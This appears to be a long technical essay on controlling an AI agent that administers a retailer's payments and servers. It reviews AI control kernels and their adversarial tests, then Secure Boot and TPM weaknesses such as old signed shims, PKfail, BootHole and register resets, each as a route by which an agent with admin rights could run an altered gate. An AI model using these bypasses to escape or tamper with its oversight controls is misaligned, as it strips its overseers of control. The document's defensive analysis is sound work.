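The paper compares this design with two simpler ones on 36 simulated attacks. An agent with direct access to the payment system carried out all 36. A version that checked each proposal inside the agent's own software let through 20, including payments whose recipient changed after the check and payments that reused an old approval. The version with tokens let through none, and all three accepted the eight legitimate requests. These figures are weak evidence of real attack rates, because the test used fixed cases and no live AI model, and each version was deliberately built with or without a given check. The more useful finding is that checking a payment is much less effective if the payment can change afterward.

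### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, present the fullest attempt here to build a reference monitor for AI. Their concern is what they call escapable AI systems, which have enough access to their own software to interfere with the controls on them. Several commercial products check an agent's actions from within the agent's program, and they work only if that program calls the check. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that a real control needs four properties:

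1. Process separation. The control runs as a separate program, and the AI system cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
2. Checking before action, on the only path. Every consequential action goes through the control before it takes effect, and the deployment provides no other route.
3. Failing closed. If the control is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply that doesn't verify, the answer is no. The AI system also refuses to start without the control, and stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact.
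4. Signed evidence held outside. Every allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, and the control does not hold one of the keys that sign it.

Process separation corresponds to Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof, and the only-path property corresponds to his requirement that every access be checked. The list also includes failing closed and outside evidence, which are useful additions, but it doesn't require the control to be small.

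The kernel is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Requests reach it through four checkpoints, from the web server to the library that contacts the kernel, and each can block a request on its own. The programmers fix the kernel's list of functions when they compile it, so an agent cannot make it add a new one. Policy settings that need to change while the system runs are in a separate Python program.

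#### The machine-checked rule

Dobrin and Chmiel prove part of the fail-closed property at two levels. One proof concerns a logical model of the gate, and establishes the following for every state of the model:

- gate reports success ∧ configuration is fail-closed ⇒ kernel allowed the action ∧ no communication error occurred

The condition about configuration matters because the theorem does not cover a system configured to fail open. A companion check confirms that an operator could configure it that way.

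The other proof covers shipped code, a circuit breaker in the library that contacts the kernel. When the kernel stops responding properly, the breaker opens and refuses requests immediately. After a cooling-off period, it allows a single trial request and refuses any others while the trial is running. Whether it allows a request depends on which of three states the breaker is in, whether the cooling-off period has ended and whether a trial is already running, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The verification tool Kani confirmed that the code never lets a request through during the cooling-off period or alongside a running trial.

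The proof applies to production code, but it covers only 12 cases, which a person could check by hand, and Dobrin and Chmiel also include a test that runs all of them. They have tested the code that evaluates policies, signs permissions and maintains the log, but have not proved it correct. For those parts, the kernel falls well short of a fully verified one such as seL4.

The project's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on tests. Dobrin and Chmiel first wrote the kernel in Python. Before switching to a Rust version, they confirmed that the two versions gave identical output on 1,000 test requests, apart from four fields they expected to differ. Once the Rust version was in use, the first full daily comparison found nine differences that sampled checks had missed.

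#### The test with 704 refusals

The test used ARYA Labs' own AI, a "world model" that proposes and applies changes to its own components. It is a deterministic program, not a language model. Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at the company, built a replica of the production system and tested it against an adversary that tried to rewrite the protected core. The core consisted of the policy, the AI's autonomy settings, the checkpoint for self-modifications, the kernel and the list of permitted connections.

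The adversary attempted 1,000 self-modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate test, 6,240 adversarial exchanges with the authorisation system also produced no bypass.

The kill-switch result is what the retailer's directors would want, since a stop order should block everything, not only what looks dangerous. The 704 refusals show that, in a full running system, the kernel consistently applied its central rule that nobody may change the core without a genuine signed authorisation. They provide less evidence for premise 2, because the adversary made its attempts through the system's normal route for self-modification. The test therefore mostly measured how the kernel judges requests that reach it, and could not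 establish that no other route existed.

The 704 refusals would put a limit on the likely failure rate if each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes would then be (1 − p)^704, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.4 per cent, so the test would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower than that. Even then, the guarantee would be weak, because at a rate of 0.4 per cent another 1,000 attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one success, and one may be enough to change the rules for everything that follows.

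The attempts were not independent, however, because an adaptive adversary uses what it learns from each refusal in its later attempts. The kernel also gave the same reason for all 704 refusals, so they provide less evidence than 704 independent tests would. If each of the core's five parts counted as one independent test, the same calculation would allow a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. That figure is no more reliable than 0.4 per cent, but the difference shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate attempt.

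Anderson's panel discussed "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them, and concluded that if a team failed, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". That seems slightly too harsh here, since the test could have exposed a badly connected kernel and did not. But the same people built the AI, the control and the adversary, and the evidence for this test comes from their own records of a larger system, whereas outsiders can repeat the proofs and most of the other tests with the public code. Dobrin and Chmiel say that the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried, and that they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment. They also did not confirm that changes persisted after the kernel authorised them.

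#### What the design leaves out

Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the operator can trust the machine the AI runs on, the network checkpoints, and the systems that hold the operator's keys. In the test, they also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or alter the policy program's environment. These are large assumptions for the retailer because its agent administers servers.

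The kernel also does not prevent misuse of the operator's key. If the key's holder signs a harmful policy, the kernel will enforce it. Outsiders with the public key could discover the misuse later from the log. Preventing it would require a threshold signature, which needs several key holders to sign and which Dobrin and Chmiel have only prototyped.

The kernel also does not evaluate text, so misleading advice passes through. It does not prevent leaks through the pattern of its refusals, a small instance of Lampson's problem. An attacker who floods the kernel with requests can cause an outage, during which the AI can do nothing consequential.

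### What other designs have to trust

Other designs from 2026 draw the boundary of the trusted computing base in different places. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of operating system for agents that controls their identity, inputs, memory and actions. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that translates each proposed action into a standard form before deciding on it, so that "release to production" and "deploy to prod" fall under the same rule. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer.

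| Design | Main parts inside the TCB | If the agent acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | Kernel, policy program, host machine, network checkpoints, key systems | The deployment should provide no route |
| AgentKernel | Identity registry, local kernel, three adapters, part of the operating system's kernel, cryptography | The adapters should be the only route; the operating system also restricts tools |
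| Faramesh | Translator, decision engine, log | The tool should refuse an action that has no permit |
| PunkGo | Log, budget ledger, permission checker, format checker, proof generator | The action happens and leaves no record |
| Authority-Inference Separation | Agent and mandate records, policy checker, approval step, token service, payment adapters | The payment adapter should refuse an action that has no token |

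AgentKernel has the widest reach and the largest TCB, and Zou and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim it is small. They enforce limits on tools through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, and they assume that the kernel works correctly. That kernel is far too large to satisfy premise 1. Some of their filters are also language models, which assess suspicious text and ambiguous actions. These filters can catch things that fixed rules miss, but nobody can verify them the way researchers verified seL4. Zou and colleagues do keep fixed rules on the main path for actions and use a model only in unclear cases. They have left formal proofs for later work.

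Faramesh's list of trusted components is short partly because Fatmi places tools outside the TCB, while assuming that they follow the checkpoint's decisions. A tool that ignored a refusal would break the policy, so under the usual definition tools belong inside the TCB. The translator is also difficult to build, since it must recognise when two differently worded requests would have the same effect. Bugs in earlier verified systems tended to occur in this sort of connecting code.

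Fatmi's test results are hard to reconcile. In one table, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Elsewhere he reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, calculated as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, that means about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately during the test.

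PunkGo's TCB is compact, but its kernel does not carry out actions for the agent. The agent runs a command itself and then reports the result. Zhang says the kernel records what agents claim without checking whether it happened, so the kernel is not authoritative for actions in the outside world. If the retailer replaced its gate with PunkGo, the agent would need the bank credentials, and a refusal would keep a payment out of the log without preventing it. Zhang's threat model also excludes anyone with full administrative control of the computer, who could rebuild the log from scratch. The retailer's agent might have such control if it administered that machine.

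All five designs depend on something outside the checking component. Zou and colleagues note that the checks are incomplete if an agent keeps its own passwords or direct access, and they make the deployer responsible for preventing this. Gong and colleagues add that a complete record of the actions inside the system does not prove that nothing happened outside it. To check for outside payments, a company has to compare the record with the bank's list.

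The retailer can therefore do more to make premise 2 hold at the bank than in the gate's code. If the bank accepts payments from the company's account only when the gate's key has signed them, an old password in a forgotten file can't be used to make payments. The bank's signature check then becomes part of the TCB, which is a reasonable trade-off for not having to find every forgotten file. But this protects only one account at one bank. The agent also orders goods on credit and rents servers, and in each case the company needs the other party to reject any request the gate has not approved, which a supplier who accepts orders by email probably won't do.

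## Secure boot: starting only signed code

If the bank accepts only payments signed with the gate's key, an intruder's easiest way to steal the money is to compromise the gate. An intruder who replaced the gate's program with an altered copy could use that key once the machine restarted and ran the copy. To prevent this, Premise 3 requires that every time the machine starts, it runs the gate program that the directors approved. The standard technique is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if that stage's code carries an accepted signature.

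Nearly all modern PCs and servers include UEFI Secure Boot. It arrived with Windows 8 as a defence against bootkits, malicious programs that run before the operating system and can therefore hide from it (Microsoft, 2025).

### How the firmware decides what to run

The firmware stores its keys mostly as certificates. A certificate packages a public key with its holder's name and an expiry date. Microsoft and Debian's *uefi-db.md*, a set of notes for Linux developers, describe four stores:

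- The platform key (PK) usually belongs to the manufacturer. Its holder decides who may have a key-exchange key.
- The key-exchange keys (KEKs) belong to Microsoft and the manufacturer. Anyone who holds one can change both of the lists below.
- The allowed list (db) contains certificates and the hashes of individual programs.
- The forbidden list (dbx) contains the same kinds of entry and overrides the allowed list.

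An ordinary start uses only the two lists. The platform key and key-exchange keys matter when somebody wants to change them. For a program x, the firmware applies this rule:

- run x ⇔ (db contains x's hash, or a certificate in db vouches for x's signature) ∧ (dbx contains neither x's hash nor that certificate)

On a Windows machine, x is the Windows Boot Manager, which then verifies and starts Windows. Linux needs an extra stage, because every Linux distribution builds its own bootloader and Microsoft would have to sign each new version of each one. Microsoft instead signs a small program called a shim, which contains the distributor's own certificate. The start then goes as follows:

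1. The firmware checks the shim against its two lists and runs it.
2. The shim uses the distributor's certificate to check the main bootloader, usually a program called GRUB2.
3. GRUB2 checks the Linux kernel with the same certificate.
4. The kernel takes control of the machine.

The distributor can now release new bootloaders and kernels without having Microsoft sign each one. A shim can also accept machine owner keys, which the owner adds while physically at the machine.

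Secure Boot stops checking signatures once the kernel takes over, which happens before the gate starts. An ordinary Linux kernel will run any program that an administrator installs, so a correctly signed kernel could start an altered gate. The retailer has to extend the chain of checks to cover the gate, for example by putting a hash of the gate's whole disk into the signed start-up files so that the kernel rejects a disk that does not match.

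### What a pass proves

A program passes the signature check if someone with an accepted private key signed exactly those bytes and the machine's forbidden list doesn't block them. The check can't show whether the signer read the code, whether the code has flaws, whether a newer version has fixed them, or whether the owner wanted the program on this machine.

The directors approved one program, but a typical server will start anything that Microsoft or the manufacturer has ever signed, unless it is on the server's forbidden list. Each shim among those programs adds more signers whose programs the server will start. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a 2026 report by the security company ESET, some old shims accept fewer than ten other programs and some accept close to a hundred. An attacker can therefore run unsigned code without forging a signature, by finding one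 of these programs that allows it and copying that program onto the target.

Putting it there usually takes administrator rights or physical access. An outside criminal must first gain those rights, perhaps through another flaw. An AI agent that administers the retailer's servers has them from the start. So if the gate ran on one of those servers, Secure Boot would be the main obstacle to the agent running an altered gate.

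### Signed programs with flaws

In April 2020 the security company Eclypsium told GRUB2's maintainers about BootHole, a flaw in how the boot loader reads its unsigned settings file. A specially written file could use the flaw to take control of the start-up. Ubuntu's *BootHole* (2020) explains that the attacker needed administrator rights or physical access. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* (2020) warned that Windows machines were exposed as well as Linux ones. Most Windows machines accepted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' boot software, so they would start a vulnerable copy of GRUB2 that an attacker had installed.

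The maintainers released fixes on 29 July 2020, less than four months after the report. Murray (2020) says in *Mitigating BootHole* that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, discovered seven related flaws in the meantime. Oracle's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713* says the effort involved around 100 people from 18 companies. Every operating system that used GRUB2 with Secure Boot needed a new bootloader, so the original flaw had probably been there for most of the eight years since Windows 8.

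BlackLotus, which ESET described in March 2023, was the first bootkit known to bypass Secure Boot in real attacks on up-to-date Windows machines. It needed administrator rights. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited in January 2022, but the older boot managers still had valid signatures, and BlackLotus brought one with it, so the patch gave no protection until the machine also blocked the old boot managers. Microsoft has since blocked vulnerable boot managers, first by hash and from April 2024 by version number. Fully fixing the problem requires revoking the 2011 certificate used to verify all of them, which ESET still expected to happen "soon" in July 2026.

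In February 2026 ESET reported eleven more programs of this kind, all of them old shims that Microsoft had signed. They came from several Linux distributions, a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostics software and the exam system of Finland's matriculation board. Every machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party boot software was exposed, whether or not it had ever run one of these products. Some of Microsoft's most tightly configured PCs leave that certificate out by default and escaped. American Megatrends (AMI), which writes firmware for many manufacturers, told CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) that its products did not contain the shims but would load them. (CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.)

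The attacker again needed administrator rights or some other way to change the boot process, but did not need to discover a new flaw. Shim's developers had fixed and publicly described one of the flaws about ten years earlier. Several companies had built their own versions from the old code and never updated them, and nobody had revoked the signed copies. Microsoft revoked all eleven on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET reported them. The ten years before the report are more worrying, because anyone who read the developers' notes in that time could have worked out what an unrepaired shim would allow.

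### A key that was never secret

Secure boot also depends on only the right people holding the signing keys. AMI supplied manufacturers with a sample platform key for testing and expected them to replace it, but several shipped products with the sample key still in place. The key's private half later appeared in a data leak. The firmware security company Binarly disclosed the problem in 2024 and called it PKfail.

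The supplier had given the platform key to many companies, so it was hardly secret even before it leaked. After the leak, anyone with access to an affected machine could sign malicious code that the machine would accept, because the platform key is at the top of the Secure Boot key hierarchy. SecurityWeek's *PKfail Vulnerability Allows Secure Boot Bypass on Hundreds of Computer Models* reports that Binarly found the key in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024, for hundreds of models from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu, Supermicro and others.

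Dell and Supermicro said they had fixed their products. HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu said none of their supported products were affected. This is consistent with Binarly's finding if the affected models were out of support, but in that case those machines may never be fixed.

PKfail was easy to avoid and, once somebody looked, easy to detect. It lasted twelve years because the affected machines seemed to work normally. Secure Boot was on and blocked unsigned programs, and no ordinary test would have shown the owner that strangers could sign programs that the machine would accept.

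### A shell inside the firmware

The firmware generally treats programs stored in its own memory chip as part of itself and runs them without checking their signatures. Some manufacturers include a UEFI Shell among these programs, a command-line tool for repair staff that can read and change the machine's memory directly. Anyone who can use the shell can switch off the signature check, so many firmware versions remove the shell from the list of programs to start whenever Secure Boot is on.

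CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026), published on 8 September, describes how that precaution failed. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium found that an attacker who could change the machine's start-up settings could make the shell available again. Gigabyte traced the problem in its products to a logic error in the code that removes the shell, and said that exploiting it required full administrator rights. The shell and the signature check both worked as intended, but the attacker could reach the shell by a route that the firmware didn't check, just as an agent with a second route to the bank could avoid a check on the first.

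CERT/CC had notified most of the vendors on 8 April, exactly five months earlier. Gigabyte planned to release its fix by mid-July. When the note came out, four of the 22 companies on CERT/CC's list were affected, two were not, and the status of the other 16, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, was unknown. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. Insyde, another firmware company, believes it came from EDK II, the open-source code on which many manufacturers base their firmware. An AI system has found a separate flaw in the part of EDK II that starts a machine over a network.

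This case is easy to confuse with a third CERT/CC note from the same summer, *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), which also concerns UEFI Shells. Those shells are separate files signed by a hardware company, and ESET reported both them and the shims.

| CERT/CC note | Published | Programs covered | Machines exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU#616257 | 9 June 2026 | Eleven old shims signed by Microsoft | Those that accept Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate | Microsoft's update to the forbidden list |
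| VU#457458 | 18 June 2026 | Eleven UEFI Shells and one copy of GRUB2, signed by hardware companies | Those that accept the particular company's certificate | That company's additions to the forbidden list |
| VU#718077 | 8 September 2026 | UEFI Shells stored inside the firmware | Those whose firmware contains a shell and fails to keep it hidden | New firmware |

Shells inside the firmware and signed files need different repairs. Updating the forbidden list does not block a shell inside the firmware, because the firmware never checks the shell against the list. Signed files do need to be added to the list, because releasing new software does not disable old copies. Gigabyte said it would drop its signed tool from its update package, but an attacker can still use a copy downloaded earlier until the list includes the tool.

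### Why revocation is slow and risky

Revocation withdraws acceptance of a validly signed key or program. In UEFI Secure Boot, that means adding an entry to the forbidden list on every machine, and the list has little room. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, a document by shim's developers, the response to the BootHole flaw in GRUB2 added 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a machine typically has for revocations. Three events of that size would nearly fill the space. So many hashes were necessary because each distribution had built its own GRUB2 from the same flawed source code. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett points out on his blog, mjg59, that there isn't room for another full set of hashes each time somebody finds a new flaw in GRUB2.

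Revoking a certificate takes one entry, but it blocks every program signed under it, including those with nothing wrong with them. Shim's developers note that even the narrower certificates under Microsoft's main one usually cover a year of signed programs.

The greater danger is that the forbidden list will come to include a bootloader that a machine still uses, so that neither the machine nor its old recovery disc will start. CERT/CC therefore advises administrators to update the allowed list and the boot software before adding revocations. *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (Burmashev, 2024) mentions updates that year that broke computers set up to run both Windows and Linux. Because of this risk, vendors test for months, while attackers can already use the flaw. For the eleven shims, the original date of 19 May slipped by three weeks.

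Since BootHole, developers have had a more compact method. Each boot program carries a generation number, which goes up whenever its developers fix a security flaw, and the machine stores a minimum for each program:

- run x only if generation(x) ≥ minimum for that kind of program

Suppose a fix raises GRUB2's generation number from 3 to 4. Changing one number, the minimum allowed generation, to 4 then blocks every older build from every distributor. Shim's developers call this Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), and Microsoft has a similar system for its own boot manager.

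The shim, not the firmware, does the SBAT check, and shims older than version 15.3 have no code for it. An attacker who starts the machine with one of these old shims can load a GRUB2 that SBAT forbids. SBAT therefore works only after the older, slower method has blocked every shim that predates SBAT, and nobody has a list of those shims. According to ESET, public records of which shims Microsoft signed begin in 2017.

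### The certificates that expired in 2026

Secure Boot does not automatically reject old programs when the certificates behind them expire. Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011. In 2026, the one for changing the two lists expired on 24 June, the one for third-party boot software on 27 June and the one for Windows itself on 19 October.

The firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, so a machine with the 2011 certificate on its allowed list will accept programs signed under it indefinitely. This is partly helpful, because any Windows machine whose boot manager still relied on the 2011 certificate might otherwise have failed to start in October. But it also means that ESET's eleven shims would have kept working after 27 June if Microsoft had not blocked them by hash.

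Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that an outdated machine still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but can no longer get new boot managers, new revocations or fixes for flaws in the early start-up. The machine becomes less safe with each flaw that researchers find, though its owner sees no difference.

Microsoft therefore had to install 2023 certificates on Windows machines worldwide before the old ones expired. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) describes a rollout lasting most of two years, in which Microsoft withheld the update from machines until it had checked that their firmware could handle it. The June 2026 update reached the great majority of supported home PCs. Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reports that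 most compatible PCs had the new certificates by 10 July, but that Microsoft had paused the change on some models because it could cause errors or leave the owner at a screen asking for the disk's recovery key.

For home users this was a success. Most of them never noticed that the keys at the bottom of their computers had changed. It went less well for owners of old machines and for people who run servers:

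- Some PCs can't take the new certificates without new firmware, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that the manufacturer may no longer support the model.
- Windows servers were not part of the automatic rollout, so administrators had to apply the certificates themselves, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline* points out.
- On some virtual machines in Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, the new key-exchange key failed to install. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) still listed the problem as open in July and told customers to wait for a fix.

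*Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in late October that the last of the 2011 certificates had expired and that machines without the replacements still started but no longer received boot repairs. The retailer's gate could easily be on such a machine, since it runs on a server that has worked without trouble for years and that nobody wants to restart.

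### Who holds the root in practice

Microsoft writes that Secure Boot is designed so that only the manufacturer can authorise changes "at this root level". The manufacturer normally holds the platform key. Microsoft holds a key-exchange key on most PCs and signs most of the code that those PCs start. ESET concludes that Microsoft effectively decides what may run during boot.

The vendors have good reasons for the arrangement. Most owners could not manage signing keys, and those who lost theirs couldn't update their machines. A common set of certificates lets a new computer start Windows, most versions of Linux and a repair disc without preparation, and it lets one company send a revocation to everybody. The firmware also cannot distinguish an owner who is logged in as administrator from malware that has obtained administrator rights. If the owner could change the root from the running system,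 the malware and the retailer's agent could too.

Free-software advocates object that secure boot protects a machine against its owner if the owner can't control which software it accepts. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, called the wider programme of trusted computing "treacherous computing". The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that whoever controls such a system gains enormous power over everyone who depends on it. They were worried mainly about media companies restricting what people do with files and software companies locking customers in, and Secure Boot has not been used that way in most homes. But the point about power still applies to the gate, because two named people are meant to have the last word, and two outside companies can approve software for the machine that enforces their decisions.

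Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let a physically present person bypass the restrictions. Supporters of trusted computing replied that other people could then no longer rely on what the machine reported about itself. This objection is serious when a film company wants assurance about a stranger's laptop, but much weaker when the owner is also the one who needs the assurance, as at the retailer.

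The machine owner keys in a shim are a limited form of override. Adding one requires physical presence, so an agent would need a body or an employee's help. But these keys only add to what the machine accepts, and leave Microsoft's certificates in place. Many PCs and servers also let the owner replace the platform key itself from the firmware's setup menu. The directors could install their own platform key and key-exchange key, empty the allowed list, and add a single hash for the start-up program they approved. The firmware would then refuse everything else, including all eleven shims. It would also refuse every old version of the directors' own program, because each update would replace the previous hash.

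This is the closest Secure Boot comes to meeting premise 3, but it takes work. Network and graphics cards often contain start-up code that Microsoft signed, and a card may not function if the machine rejects that code. One of the 2023 certificates helps because it covers code on cards but not third-party bootloaders. The directors would also have to approve every update themselves and guard keys that attackers would now have a strong reason to steal. They might not be able to do this on a rented virtual machine, because the cloud company's software stores the lists.

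Even then, the allowed list governs only what the firmware loads from outside. A flaw in the approved bootloader, as in BootHole, would still let an attacker in, and so would a shell inside the firmware. The manufacturer still controls the firmware. Many machines have a lower-level check that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but leaked signing keys and flaws in the permanent start-up code of some chips have undermined it. By taking over the keys, the directors can cut the number of parties who can change what starts on the gate's machine from dozens to two, themselves and the manufacturer.

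## Measured boot: recording what was started

Even after installing their own keys, the directors could not tell from their office whether the signature checks had worked. If a flaw in the bootloader let an altered gate start, the server would probably respond much as before. Premise 4 therefore requires an accurate record of what started, which the directors can compare with what they approved.

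Measured boot is the usual way to record what code a machine started. Each boot stage records a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before running it. Measured boot does not block any code, so a malicious bootloader will still run, but its hash will be recorded. Secure boot blocks code that has no accepted signature, but it need not record what it lets through. Many machines, including ordinary Windows PCs, use both.

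### Registers that software can only add to

The machine keeps the record in a trusted platform module (TPM), which can be a separate chip on the main board or a firmware service inside the processor. A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers, each just large enough for one hash. By convention, the first eight are for the firmware and start-up settings, and the next eight are for the operating system. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only ask the TPM to extend one:

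- new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

A toy hash small enough to work out by hand shows the effect. It multiplies the register's old value by 3, adds the new measurement, squares the result, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose the register starts at 0. The firmware measures the bootloader as 12, the bootloader measures the kernel as 25, and the kernel measures the gate as 40. An altered kernel would measure 26.

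| Register after | Approved software | Altered kernel | Kernel and gate in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Second measurement | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| Third measurement | 87 | 1 | 65 |

The order of the measurements matters because each result feeds into the next calculation. The same three measurements give 87 in the right order and 65 in a wrong one.

The altered kernel can't remove its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran. The register already holds 88, and anything the kernel sends is hashed together with that value. The kernel could start an altered gate and still report 40, but the register would end at 1 instead of 87. With the toy hash, an intruder could try every number and find that reporting 22 brings the register to 87, but with SHA-256 that search is infeasible.

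### The event log

The directors can see from a final value of 1 that something differed, but not what. The firmware and operating system therefore keep an event log, which lists the measurements in order with a note on each. The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit, but the directors can detect such edits by repeating the calculation from the log and comparing the result with the register. If the intruder changes the kernel's entry from 26 to 25, the calculation gives 87, while the register still holds 1. In an unedited log, the first unexpected entry identifies the first altered stage, and later entries are only as reliable as that stage.

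The comparison can't reveal code that nobody measured, because such code is missing from both the log and the register. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, looked for gaps by recording every command that passed between a virtual machine and its software TPM. They tested 2020 to 2025 versions of systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems, and started each version 1,000 times. The commands matched the logs, but some entries were in separate files, so a checker who requested only the main log could not have accounted for the register values. One component had been adding a measurement since 2016, but its documentation didn't mention it until 2021.

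The retailer's own gate would probably be recorded in one of those separate files, because it starts after the kernel. Linux measures ordinary programs with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which keeps its own list because it can produce hundreds of entries. The directors would need that list too, and would have to work out the expected values for their particular server, since Lacko and Švenda found no standard pattern.

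### Sealing a secret to a known state

A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM releases it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. If the directors seal the gate's payment key to the value 87, a machine with an altered kernel or gate will still start, but it won't get the key, so it can't spend money between the restart and the next inspection.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works this way. Once Windows has the disk key, it extends one of the registers again so that software starting later can't get the key. The gate could take the same precaution.

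The drawback is that every legitimate update changes the measurements. If the directors forget to reseal the key before updating the kernel, the gate will start without it and payments will stop. Many systems avoid this by sealing to something less exact. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) explains that Windows 11 by default relies on a register for the Secure Boot settings, including the certificate used to verify the boot program. An old boot program with a known flaw can therefore produce the same value as its replacement if one certificate covers both and nobody has revoked the old program. The directors should seal to the hashes of the programs themselves, despite the extra work.

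### Starting the measurement later

Measurements that begin at power-on include the firmware's millions of lines of code. In *OSLO* (2007), Kauer argued for using newer processors to begin a fresh chain of measurements while the machine is already running, which shortens the chain and can shrink the TCB. He built a bootloader that did this on AMD processors. In Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a special instruction resets a separate group of registers. The processor then measures a module signed by Intel, and that module measures the software to be launched.

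Some firmware keeps running beneath the operating system, even though a launch with Intel's TXT is meant to make whatever ran earlier irrelevant. Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska found that TXT did not measure this firmware, and used it to compromise the launch. They later found a bug in Intel's signed module.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, found another gap in tboot, a widely used open-source program for TXT launches. TXT measured tboot's instructions but not the changeable data that helped determine which instructions ran. An intruder could therefore alter tboot's behaviour without changing its measurement. Han and colleagues wrote a fix, which the project adopted. Late launch removes a lot of code from the chain, but the retailer would still depend on Intel, the launcher and some of the manufacturer's firmware.

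### Dishonest firmware and exposed wires

Without late launch, the record is only as reliable as the first code that measures anything. Malicious firmware can report the hash of the approved version in place of its own, and every later entry will look right. In 2013 Butterworth and colleagues exploited a flawed update process to install firmware of their choosing, after which neither BitLocker nor Linux's measurements could be relied on. Firmware can also omit measurements without being malicious. One Gigabyte desktop that Han and colleagues tested left out two that the standard requires.

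A separate TPM chip is also vulnerable because its messages travel over wires on the main board. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018) showed that a device inserted between the chip and the processor could undermine measured boot and sealing. An attacker may also obtain a disk key just by listening, since the TPM may send the key to the processor unencrypted after unsealing it. Werling, Zahin and Seifert put the price of listening equipment at $1,499 for a professional instrument and about $10 for the cheapest published method. Encrypting the messages stops a listener from reading them, but it doesn't help against an attacker who starts the machine with their own software and can communicate with the TPM directly.

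### Registers that attackers could reset

The extend rule protects the record only if the registers return to zero when the whole machine restarts and at no other time. An attacker who can reset the TPM without restarting the machine can replay the measurements of a healthy start into the registers, and most of those measurements are in the event log.

Kauer discovered in 2004 that some early TPMs allowed this. In 2025, Werling, Zahin and Seifert did it to a laptop and a desktop with current chips, both running Windows 11 with its default disk encryption. With less than ten minutes of physical access and cables costing at most $5, they could read the whole disk. A software update can't change how the chip is wired, so they recommend requiring a PIN on existing machines and building TPMs into the processor in new ones.

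The attack that Han and colleagues described in 2018 is more worrying for the retailer because it required only administrator rights. When a computer sleeps, its TPM may lose power and has to restore the registers on waking. The TPM 2.0 standard didn't specify clearly enough what should happen if no values had been saved. On some machines the registers reset to zero, and software could then fill them with false measurements.

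Han and colleagues reset the registers on all six of the TPM 2.0 machines they tested, from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and Asus, but couldn't reproduce the full record on one Gigabyte desktop. The attack failed on all five machines with the older TPM 1.2, four of which disabled the TPM until a restart. One Dell model, tested with both versions, was vulnerable only with TPM 2.0. In 2019, *BitLeaker* extended the finding to firmware TPMs.

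Intel and Dell were preparing new firmware when Han and colleagues published, but each owner still had to install it. The retailer could also turn off the sleep function, which a server rarely needs.

### Keys and counters inside the TPM

When somebody elsewhere asks for the registers, the TPM signs them, so its signing key has to stay secret.

In 2017, researchers including Švenda disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a library that Infineon had used in its security chips for about five years. The library chose RSA keys from such a narrow range that anyone could compute some private keys from the public ones. Computing a common 2,048-bit private key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or a few weeks on several thousand rented ones. Owners had to update their chips' firmware and then replace the keys the chips had already made.

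Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found in *TPM-FAIL* that the time some TPMs took to sign depended on the secret key. They recovered 256-bit private keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate TPM chip by timing signatures. Both manufacturers released updates.

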